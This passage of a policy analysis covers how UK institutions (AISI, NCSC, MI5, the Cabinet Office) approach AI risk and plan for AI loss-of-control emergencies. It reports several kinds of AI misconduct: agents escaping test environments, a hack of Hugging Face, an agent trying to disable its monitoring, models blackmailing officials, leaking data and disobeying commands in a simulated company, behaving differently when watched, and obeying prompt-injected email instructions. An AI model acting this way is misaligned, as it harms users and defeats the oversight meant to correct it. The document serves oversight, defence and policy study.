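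The institute continued its research on loss of control. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led. The institute's control team designs ways to supervise a model that might not be trustworthy, such as having an AI monitor flag suspicious behaviour for a person to check. Its alignment team funds research on getting models to do what people intend.

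The institute's testing programme also continued without a break. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of results, some from before the renaming. It found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

This continuity matters for the question of cause. Loss of control involves no hostile state or criminal, so a team that studied only conventional security threats might well have dropped it. The institute kept it, probably because its researchers had joined government to work on it and because ministers could describe it as a "serious" risk. The word "security" in the new name was broad enough to cover loss of control but not discrimination, although a biased system can seriously harm a great many people.

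### The objection that security crowds out other harms

Some critics thought the new name made an existing imbalance worse. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups had written to Sunak complaining that the event neglected the workers and communities AI was already affecting. After the renaming, the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope.

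The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It thought the partnership with the defence laboratory showed that the British government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security. AI Now worried that attackers could exploit weaknesses in such systems, so using them there could itself threaten national security. A body that tests models for danger might also find it awkward to criticise the armed forces' use of them, especially with Ministry of Defence scientists as partners.

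The government replied that others were responsible for addressing social harms. Kyle pointed to his department's work on AI assurance (methods for checking that a system is trustworthy) and to its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds attempts to reduce bias. In October 2025 a Lords minister, Baroness Lloyd, said more generally that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, under rules that include data protection, competition and equality law (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

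It is reasonable for AISI to specialise, because few other public bodies can test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, whereas an equality regulator already knows how to recognise discrimination. The fact that AISI does nothing about bias also does not mean that British regulators do less about it.

The reply is weaker on resources and coverage. Ministers launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023 with about £400,000, compared with £100 million for the taskforce. The comparison is a little unfair, since regulators have their own budgets, but it gives some idea of what ministers considered urgent. The Ada Lovelace Institute had also identified gaps in regulators' coverage that year, so someone rejected by a biased hiring tool could not always count on a regulator to step in.

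The complaint has continued under Labour. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI regulation that focused on discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. The government's reply was due on 14 November, but ministers had not published one by 17 November. Late replies are common in Westminster, but that same month the prime minister was preparing a major intervention on a different AI risk.

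### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and quickly abolished DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, science and innovation moved to the business department, and telecoms and online safety moved to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office.

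For the first time, the people who test frontier models belonged to the same part of government as those who write the National Risk Register and run COBR. An official drafting a scenario about an AI agent could now ask a colleague how likely a model was to behave as the scenario described. If a real incident occurred, the testers could advise ministers in the crisis meeting. Before the move, both required going through another department.

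The move could not have affected the 2026 register, which had come out eight days earlier. The fact sheet did not say which department would take over the separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. In October the Cabinet Office named loss of control as a danger to essential services. This may be an early result of the move, although that summer's incidents with AI agents would have been reason enough.

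The government's aim in making the change was to put its main priorities at the centre, and on AI it mostly talked about growth and better public services. It did not give risk planning as a reason. The same reorganisation moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for threats to national security, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. That move suggests the government was not trying to gather technology security in one place.

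The new AI Taskforce, which Burnham set up at the same time, has similar priorities. Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce itself reports to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, and to the head of the civil service. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, its remit is to transform public services and unlock growth across the country. Narayan did mention securing the country, after reindustrialisation and before support for public services. *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) reported that ministers again took the Vaccines Taskforce as their model.

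The 2026 taskforce has much the same job that Sunak gave its predecessor in April 2023, before its direction changed that summer. AISI is a separate body and now has to compete with the taskforce for the same ministers' attention.

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition of DSIT a mistake. She argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that one department had been able to consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital services. Narayan now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contained the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also doubted that centralising AI would speed up its use, since the digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

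Dunlop was writing mainly about adoption and coordination. The case for the Cabinet Office is stronger on risk, because it already has the job of coordinating other departments in an emergency. Outside scrutiny is less certain. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet AISI, and its chair complained in a 7 September letter, released by UK Parliament, that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

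Some campaigners wanted a more formal change in AI's status. One told Fortune (2026) in July that success would mean the government recognising superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) as a national and global security threat. Ministers had not done this, although they had put AISI inside the department that keeps the national list of such threats.

### Burnham on human control

On 30 November, Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair the Commons select committees. He had received a letter the day before from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023.

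Their main warning was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with no human involvement. The two directors wrote that companies were already using AI to develop their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up the work. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would work for much more capable systems.

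Another passage in the letter creates a problem for the risk register. According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), De Zoete and Burnikell thought that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already happening. British officials update their risk assessments as evidence comes in. If AISI is right, waiting for that evidence could be too late for this risk, and they would have to act on expert judgement much earlier than they normally do.

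Burnham told the MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always remain in control of AI. He wanted international agreement on four "guardrails". The first was control, meaning that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. The second was that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third was that independent experts should check whether developers were managing the risks. The prime minister suggested that these experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript that committee member Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The fourth guardrail was that AI should be a force for good and that developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

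The emphasis had shifted considerably since the 2023 white paper, which gave regulators five principles, including fairness and the ability to challenge a decision. Neither is among the four guardrails that Burnham, as prime minister, took to Parliament in person. Human control, which was not a separate principle in 2023, now comes first. The two lists have different purposes, since regulators use the older one for everyday AI and Burnham was addressing other governments about the most advanced models.

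He was unusually open about who had shaped his position, naming AISI, other world leaders, and the AI companies, some of whose leaders had told him intervention was needed. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He also credited Sunak with setting up the institute. His main evidence from the security agencies concerned misuse: the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. As in 2023, company leaders and researchers in government did most to bring the issue of human control to the prime minister's attention.

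Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives it the job of unlocking AI's opportunities and managing AI safely. A committee this senior could settle which department is responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, which British officials have never said publicly. It could equally spend most of its time on growth. The same announcement refers to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not specify AISI's share.

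The international part of the plan is the "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI safety that Burnham hopes to reach while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Fifteen of the G20's 19 member countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, so most have already accepted in principle that control is a problem. Outside checks on developers would be a bigger commitment, and Burnham described his guardrails only as the start of a conversation. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. The leaders' summit in Britain is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act.

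## What GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and MI5 say about AI

British intelligence agencies have publicly warned that hostile states, criminals and terrorists will use AI, that attackers will exploit AI systems, and that an AI system might one day cause harm without anyone directing it. The evidence behind these warnings varies a lot. The agencies have published detailed forecasts about hostile uses of AI since January 2024, but have mostly said that they are looking into the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

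### The NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025

Less than three months after the Bletchley summit, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of how AI would change the effectiveness of cyber operations over the next two years. It left out attacks on AI systems themselves and assumed that nobody would make a significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning a system that changes society as a whole, such as AGI. These limits made the forecast easier to produce but excluded the largest uncertainty. The NCSC's analysts wanted to keep the assumption under review, because a breakthrough could make it much easier to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

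They combined classified intelligence with material from industry, universities and public sources. They stated their conclusions in the standard vocabulary of British intelligence, in which "almost certain" means at least about 95%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "unlikely" 25% to 35%. Their two-year horizon matches the one the NSRA uses for malicious risks.

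The main judgement was that AI would almost certainly make cyber attacks more frequent and more damaging. It would do so by improving familiar methods. Attackers of every kind were already using it, but they would not benefit equally. The analysts sorted them into three groups by intent and capability, and estimated how much AI would help each group at each stage of an attack:

| Stage of the attack | Most capable states | Other states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
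|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

(On the NCSC's scale, plain "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift" and less than "significant uplift".)

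Novices had the most to gain, partly because they started from so little. A criminal who writes poor English can use a chatbot to produce a convincing email that appears to come from a bank. Phishing emails like this are a common first step in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. States with strong cyber forces were still best placed to do something new. Training an AI model to write malware that security filters miss would take a large collection of good malware, and the analysts saw a realistic possibility that some states already had one.

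The NCSC's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, told the NCSC's annual conference that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. The NCSC was now more worried about software flaws than about phishing. After a company discloses a flaw and issues a fix, its customers need to install the fix before attackers use the flaw. Attackers already needed only days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten this further. It also expected AI to help the most skilled attackers with "zero-days", flaws that have no fix yet.

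AI can help defenders find the same flaws. But the analysts saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI-based defences by 2027, so they expected a widening gap between organisations that kept up and the many that did not. They saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences failed to improve.

The National Cyber Security Centre judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and expected that skilled people would still have to be involved. "Unlikely" here means a 25% to 35% chance, which is less reassuring than it sounds because it would put a risk in the top likelihood band of the National Risk Register. A minister who read both documents could easily form opposite impressions of the same probability.

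Neither forecast names a country, a criminal group or an incident. This is understandable when some of the evidence is secret, but it means outsiders can check the forecasts only by waiting to see what happens.

### How the forecasts compare with events

The warning about software flaws has held up well. In GCHQ's first annual lecture, at Bletchley Park in May 2026, its director, Anne Keast-Butler, said that frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technology that society uses every day. The full text is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

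Official warnings then became more urgent. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). Two years earlier, the NCSC had been looking two years ahead. In July the NCSC also wrote about frontier AI models to the MPs who oversee financial policy, in *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026).

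The most prominent warning came on 3 November, with the NCSC's annual review. The accompanying announcement, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), has a headline about Britain "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The NCSC's underlying judgement was narrower. It considered a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure involving AI-powered malware highly likely by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). The effects of such an attack could range from some office computers at a water company being locked for a week to a regional blackout.

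Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said Britain faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He blamed old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated and that AI could now find on a huge scale, and said AI had not invented new ways to attack. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives an example from Scotland. Ransomware crippled the Western Isles council in November 2023, and auditors later found that the council had known about many of the vulnerabilities since 2021–22 but never fixed them. The attack did not require advanced AI, but AI could help attackers find similarly exposed councils much faster.

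The incident figures are harder to reconcile with the forecasts. In 2024 the NCSC's analysts wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would be the sign that attackers were using AI effectively. The NCSC classed 89 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2024 and 204 the following year, which looked like that sign. But in the year to August 2026 it counted only 80. It received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and gave support in 337 cases.

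These counts depend on which victims come forward and how the NCSC classifies their reports, so the drop does not refute the forecast. Still, the best public figures showed no AI-driven surge up to the end of August. Burnham reported a jump in AI-assisted attacks for November, which suggests that a surge may have begun since, but he gave no underlying numbers, so the jump's importance is hard to judge.

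The forecast about automation is the most interesting one to check. The AI agents in the incidents of summer 2026, such as the hack of Hugging Face, did much of what the NCSC had thought attackers were unlikely to automate before 2027. But they did it during developers' own testing, and not for a criminal or a foreign state. (An event with a 25% to 35% chance will often happen, so this does not show that the estimate was wrong.)

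In November the NCSC still expected attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques until 2028, and to keep people in charge of whole attacks. This may well be right, since criminals want to be paid and have good reason not to hand an operation to an agent that might do something else. But the forecast is little help in predicting what an agent might do when its operator is not an attacker.

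Horne had good reason to concentrate on adversaries. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported his statement in June that hostile states were behind about three quarters of cyber attacks on British infrastructure. In November he said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical infrastructure and was the best placed to do it. China has repeatedly denied such accusations. His judgement follows the usual pattern of naming an adversary and assessing its intent and capability.

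### AI systems as targets

The NCSC left attacks on AI systems out of its 2024 forecast, although it had already published guidelines on developing such systems securely. In 2025, one of its main judgements was that the growing use of AI, particularly in critical infrastructure, was almost certainly giving attackers more to attack.

They listed several techniques that already worked. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. If a company's AI assistant reads incoming email and can open the company's files, an outsider could send an email with a hidden instruction to forward the payroll, and the assistant might obey. Another is a supply chain attack, in which someone tampers with software or data that a developer gets from elsewhere. In both cases, the attacker may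 want the AI system mainly as a way into everything connected to it.

The analysts also criticised AI developers. In the rush to release the leading model, developers might put speed ahead of security, transmit data with weak encryption, or collect so much information about users that anyone who stole it could identify them. This is the closest the NCSC's forecasts come to a hazard without hostile intent, but the analysts still discussed it as an opportunity for hostile states and criminals.

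In November 2024 the government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with initial funding of £8.22 million, to study AI's effect on national security. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI and several universities. It researches how to protect AI systems and how adversaries might use them.

Researchers can demonstrate these attacks on real systems, which is good evidence that they are possible. The agencies have published much less about how often anyone has used them against British organisations.

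This question will matter more if the government's cyber defence plans succeed. Keast-Butler said GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for a national system in which AI agents would defend networks at machine speed. By November the government had committed £60 million to the first phase of this "Cyber Shield", and £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the economy. Agents that can detect an attack and respond on their own need broad access and permission to act quickly, and an attacker who took control of one would gain both. Even without an attacker, an agent that misunderstood its task could do a lot of damage to systems that hospitals or power companies depend on.

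The argument for building it anyway is strong, because a defence that waits for a person to approve each step will often be too late if attackers use AI to exploit a flaw within hours. But under the plan, GCHQ is also helping to make AI systems more autonomous, a trend it has warned about.

### MI5's speech of October 2025

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave his annual public update on threats to Britain on 16 October 2025. The full text is in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025). Most of the update concerned terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. Among other figures, McCallum said that MI5 had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal Iranian-backed plots in a year, and that the number of people it was investigating for state-threat activity had risen by 35%.

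Near the end, McCallum described AI as "one last risk". He said would-be terrorists were trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, while hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. MI5 also used AI, for instance to find the one picture containing a gun in a large collection of images. He added that MI5 needed to "scope out" a possible future danger from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

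He hedged this heavily, saying that he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and was on the whole optimistic about technology. He said AI might never "mean" to harm anyone, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to do so. He gave no example, probability or date, and described no investigation. He said people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking deeply about the subject, and that the three were "on the case".

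News reports were less careful. Holden (2025) mentioned the *Terminator* films in the second sentence, which McCallum had probably hoped to avoid. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on tackling rogue AI, which is a slightly stronger claim than saying they were scoping out a possible future risk.

This was apparently the first MI5 annual update to raise the possibility. The summaries at the top of MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021) and *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) mention terrorism and hostile states but not AI. techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024) also deals mainly with terrorism and hostile states. McCallum may have mentioned AI before, since a summary can omit a passing remark, but it had evidently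 not been a major theme.

If so, MI5 first raised the subject in its annual update two years after Sunak's government had put "unintended issues of control" into the Bletchley Declaration. AI researchers and Sunak had both raised the danger publicly well before the head of MI5 did. Intelligence officials may well have discussed it in private, since the director of GCHQ had advised the Frontier AI Taskforce from 2023.

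McCallum's words were useful to people who wanted the government to act, because few members of the Lords would dismiss the head of MI5 as an alarmist, while a peer who cites a campaign group has to defend the group's motives and expertise. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum in his question for a short Lords debate on 8 January 2026, asking what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable.

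The question came at an awkward time for ministers, because Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models and had not yet published a bill. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs that she was considering specific areas where the government might need to act, rather than one all-encompassing bill. ControlAI, a campaign group backed by more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted a ban on developing superintelligent AI.

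The House of Lords Library reported in its briefing for the debate that experts agreed AI systems could not then undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need. McCallum's caution therefore matched expert opinion at the time. Six months later, the agents' escapes and break-ins made the question much less hypothetical.

### A new threat assessment centre

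AI had become one of the main threats in McCallum's next update, on 13 October 2026. Al-Monitor headlined its report *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). McCallum said people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". He also announced that MI5 was opening an AI Threat Assessment Centre. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reported that its staff would include experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which deals with organised crime. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats.

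McCallum said the centre's job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". Most of the realities he could describe involved people misusing AI. He said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. He also said AI was "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and could produce propaganda tailored to each reader.

The misuse that worried him most, using AI for biological weapons, had not happened yet. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that the more immediate concern was states and well-resourced groups, because AI amplifies people's existing expertise. A terrorist with good instructions would still need practical skill, materials, equipment and a way to deliver the weapon. On this view, AI helps a capable state programme before it helps a lone attacker. The NCSC had found almost the reverse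 pattern for phishing, which makes sense because phishing doesn't require a laboratory.

There was now much more to discuss about AI escaping control than in 2025, but the new evidence had come from AI developers and AISI. OpenAI told MPs on the day of McCallum's speech that more incidents with rogue agents might come to light. Intelligence agencies can learn about such incidents from the companies, or perhaps by watching networks that an agent has broken into. Recruiting spies or intercepting an enemy's messages would not be much help in either case.

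Keast-Butler had also briefly mentioned autonomy in her May lecture. She said that as AI became more autonomous, everyone had an "intergenerational duty" to harness and secure it for good, but she did not describe how it might go wrong. She spent more of the lecture on Russia, China and the value of data, and said that she and the heads of MI5 and MI6 saw the world in similar ways. Her remark shows that GCHQ was aware of the subject, but it is very weak evidence of how serious GCHQ thought the danger was.

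### Assessing a hazard that has no enemy

McCallum's word "actor" comes naturally to an intelligence officer, because actors have aims and much of an intelligence agency's work is finding out what they are. The NCSC's analysts also began their 2024 table by rating the intent of each group of attackers. With an AI agent, this habit could lead officials to look for a motive when the real cause was a badly worded instruction or a fault in training. It could also draw their attention to dramatic escapes and away from passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop checking AI systems' decisions. MI5 would have no plot to discover in that case, and there might be no single event to report.

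The agencies' usual responses, such as expelling spies or publicly accusing a foreign government, would not work on an AI agent. MI5 has no regulatory authority over the developers who could change an agent's behaviour.

Secrecy is another difficulty. People who study accidents usually want to publish what went wrong so that others can avoid it, but intelligence agencies classify much of what they know. They have good reasons to do so when dealing with spies. McFadden had to declassify the 2025 forecast before businesses could read it. If the new centre keeps most of its work secret, the hospitals and utilities that may have to cope with a runaway agent will learn little from it.

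Some of the agencies' experience would transfer very well, however. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises organisations on protecting themselves from sabotage and theft, and an AI agent with access to a company's systems is a lot like an employee who might turn against the company. The House of Lords Library cites a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who gave AI models harmless business goals in a simulated company. Under stress, some blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information or disobeyed commands.

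A security manager can limit what an employee can open, and keep a record of what they do open, without knowing whether the employee would steal secrets for money, for ideology or under threat. The same precautions work on an AI agent, whether or not it has motives. Counter-intelligence officers are also used to subjects who behave well when watched, and the same behaviour is one of the main problems in testing AI models.

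Much of the NCSC's advice is useful for the same reason. Fixing a software flaw stops a Russian hacker, a ransomware gang or a misbehaving agent from exploiting it. The NCSC could therefore do a good deal about active loss of control without changing its methods much or settling whether AI systems have intentions.

Judging how likely the danger is will be harder. McCallum said the new centre would give government "a single version of the truth", so that departments did not each bring their own view. Ministers need something like that in a crisis, but officials also agreed about pandemic influenza before Covid-19, and their agreement made the mistake harder to notice. Even AISI's directors are so uncertain about AI that ministers would probably learn more from hearing where the centre's experts disagree than from a single agreed estimate.

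## Planning for an AI emergency

Officials can prepare for a serious AI incident even if they disagree about how likely it is, as they do for most of the emergencies they plan for. Someone has to notice the problem, decide that ministers need to know, stop it from getting worse, and keep hospitals and power stations running in the meantime. British planners have long done this for floods and cyber attacks, but until autumn 2026 ministers had said very little about how they would do it for an AI system that its operators could not control.

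### Detection, escalation and containment

The government commissioned research on the problem more than a year before it announced any plans. The result was *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND Europe. They defined loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write malware falls outside this definition because a person is still directing the AI.

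Somani and colleagues examined detection, escalation and containment, and found gaps in all three. Detection depends mostly on AI developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, and there are few independent evaluators to check the results. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, may not be monitored at all. Researchers also did not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be, so a developer and a government could reach different conclusions about the same odd behaviour.

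There was no clear threshold for when an AI incident should trigger an emergency response. Cyber security officials have more guidance. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, the National Cyber Security Centre has a severity scale whose top three categories are "significant incident", "highly significant incident" and "national cyber emergency". But the scale mainly measures harm. An AI agent that copied itself to an outside server without damaging anything would score low, even though that might be the easiest moment to stop it.

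Containment has a similar problem with timing. Somani and colleagues considered firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Ordinary security software scans for intruders and malicious programs, so it may not flag an agent that logs in with the password its owner gave it, at least at first.

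Many of the recommendations are for developers, who should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast ways to shut a system down. Governments should agree on a definition, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making incident reports compulsory. This division of work is sensible because developers can act fastest, but it leaves a government relying on companies it may have no power to direct.

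Any response also has limits. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that in the impossible cases, the useful work has to happen beforehand, by reducing the number of systems that an AI could attack. A crisis committee could still help people cope with the damage, but it could not end the emergency.

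### The powers that ministers lack

CLTR, the think tank behind *Future Proof*, looked at the problem from the government's side in *Preparing for AI security incidents*. It published the paper on 30 September 2025, during the Labour Party's annual conference, hoping to influence the AI bill that Labour had promised. The paper covered misuse by attackers and disruption to critical infrastructure, a wider range of incidents than RAND Europe had studied.

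CLTR took its method from Britain's strategy for biological security. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the four aims of CLTR's framework: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Officials would get information about threats from frontier AI and use it to write scenarios. Government and companies would manage known threats and rehearse the response together. In an acute incident, ministers could give the companies legally binding orders. Biological security is a fairly good model because its planners already deal with outbreaks whose cause they may not know for weeks.

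The main gap CLTR identified was legal. It wanted ministers to have the power to demand information from AI companies in an emergency, direct their actions, and restrict access to a model if necessary. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. These were among 34 proposals, according to TIME, which interviewed the report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane. He said that ministers who needed action within hours might otherwise pull levers that were "not really attached to anything". He also objected to relying on laws that were 20 or 50 years old. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is an obvious example of the former.

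CLTR had previously asked for incident reporting that covered a wider range of harms. UKAuthority reported CLTR's concern that DSIT lacked visibility of failures in public-service AI, discrimination by foundation models, and harm from AI companions and therapists. The 2025 report concentrated on security. That may have made its proposals more appealing to ministers, who had just added "security" to the name of their testing institute, but the proposals would do little for someone harmed by a chatbot therapist.

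In February 2026 CLTR turned to loss of control. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, which keeps a copy of the think tank's own page, lists a 3 February report on how the government could govern the risk. The day before, CLTR had introduced a prototype Loss of Control Observatory, a method for systematically detecting and analysing worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in the real world. An observatory partly addresses the detection gap, since outsiders can run it without waiting for developers to disclose incidents. But it can only count incidents that leave a trace outside the company, and the worst cases of the following summer happened during developers' own testing.

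That same month, an MP asked what mechanisms existed to coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control over AI. In his answer of 5 March, Narayan described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, but he named no coordinating mechanism and no one for officials to contact.

Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reported that the Alan Turing Institute's security centre had called for a dedicated AI crisis response strategy. The centre warned that people were using AI after terrorist attacks and other crises to spread falsehoods and incite violence. Powers to stop a runaway agent would be of little use in such a case, because the AI is doing what its user wants and the emergency is already under way when the AI makes it worse.

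### The measures of 12 October 2026

The incidents of summer 2026, such as an agent's escape from its test environment and the hack of Hugging Face, changed the government's approach. The first practical response was the NCSC's interim advice on AI agents, published in August. It called for isolated environments, human oversight and tight limits on access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC said it issued the advice because of several recent incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity" (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*).

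Under this advice, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. Agents that act alone need stronger controls than those that only make suggestions or wait for a person to approve each step. The organisation should give each agent its own identity on the network and have a way to switch it off. The NCSC also told organisations not to rely on safety features inside the model. A hospital or a water company can put all of these containment measures in place before an incident, without the developer's help.

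On 7 September, Narayan told the Commons about the incidents, and he referred to that statement when he announced new measures on 12 October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he said that the government was developing plans to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were working on them. Officials would need to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. He described these as "first steps" and did not publish a plan or a date for one.

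He also said that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could deal better with loss of control. One possibility was a system for identifying and reporting near misses. A near miss might be an agent that tried to disable its monitoring but failed because it lacked a permission. Nobody is hurt and there is no emergency to respond to, but officials could learn a good deal from such a case about what might happen next. They could also collect many more near misses than disasters.

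In its press release, the Cabinet Office described loss of control as a risk in which autonomous AI systems "evade human oversight". This description leaves out passive loss of control, in which people stop checking, and is narrower than RAND Europe's definition, in which oversight only has to fail.

The most concrete part of the announcement concerned cyber defence. In two pilot programmes, government experts had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 source-code repositories across 18 departments. Narayan gave no breakdown by severity, so the total is better evidence that the tools can find flaws than of how much safer the departments became. He announced an urgent extension of the programme.

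*UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that the minister expected some attacks to get through even with better defences. Emergency planners normally make the same assumption, so they plan evacuations as well as building flood walls.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill was originally about cyber attacks. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 to update existing regulations for essential services. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, its three main changes are to cover more industries, strengthen incident reporting, and give regulators and ministers more power. At the second reading, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister Ian Murray opened by describing how criminals used ransomware on 3 June 2024 against Synnovis,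 a company that processed blood tests for hospitals in south-east London.

That case explains much of the bill's design. Synnovis was a supplier, and regulators had concentrated on the organisations that provide essential services directly. The bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers, and Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the government gave diagnostic services for the NHS as an example. The bill would also regulate large data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. In a Lords debate on 14 July 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister said that managed service providers have deep access to their customers' systems. An AI agent working for one of them could have the same access.

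As introduced, the bill dealt with organisations that operate or supply important systems. It had no separate category for companies that develop AI models. The government has since proposed several changes:

- In August, it floated a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*.
- UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes government changes to the part of the bill under which ministers could issue directions when there is a risk to national security.
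- In early September, the government widened the data that organisations must consider when deciding whether to report an incident, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks.
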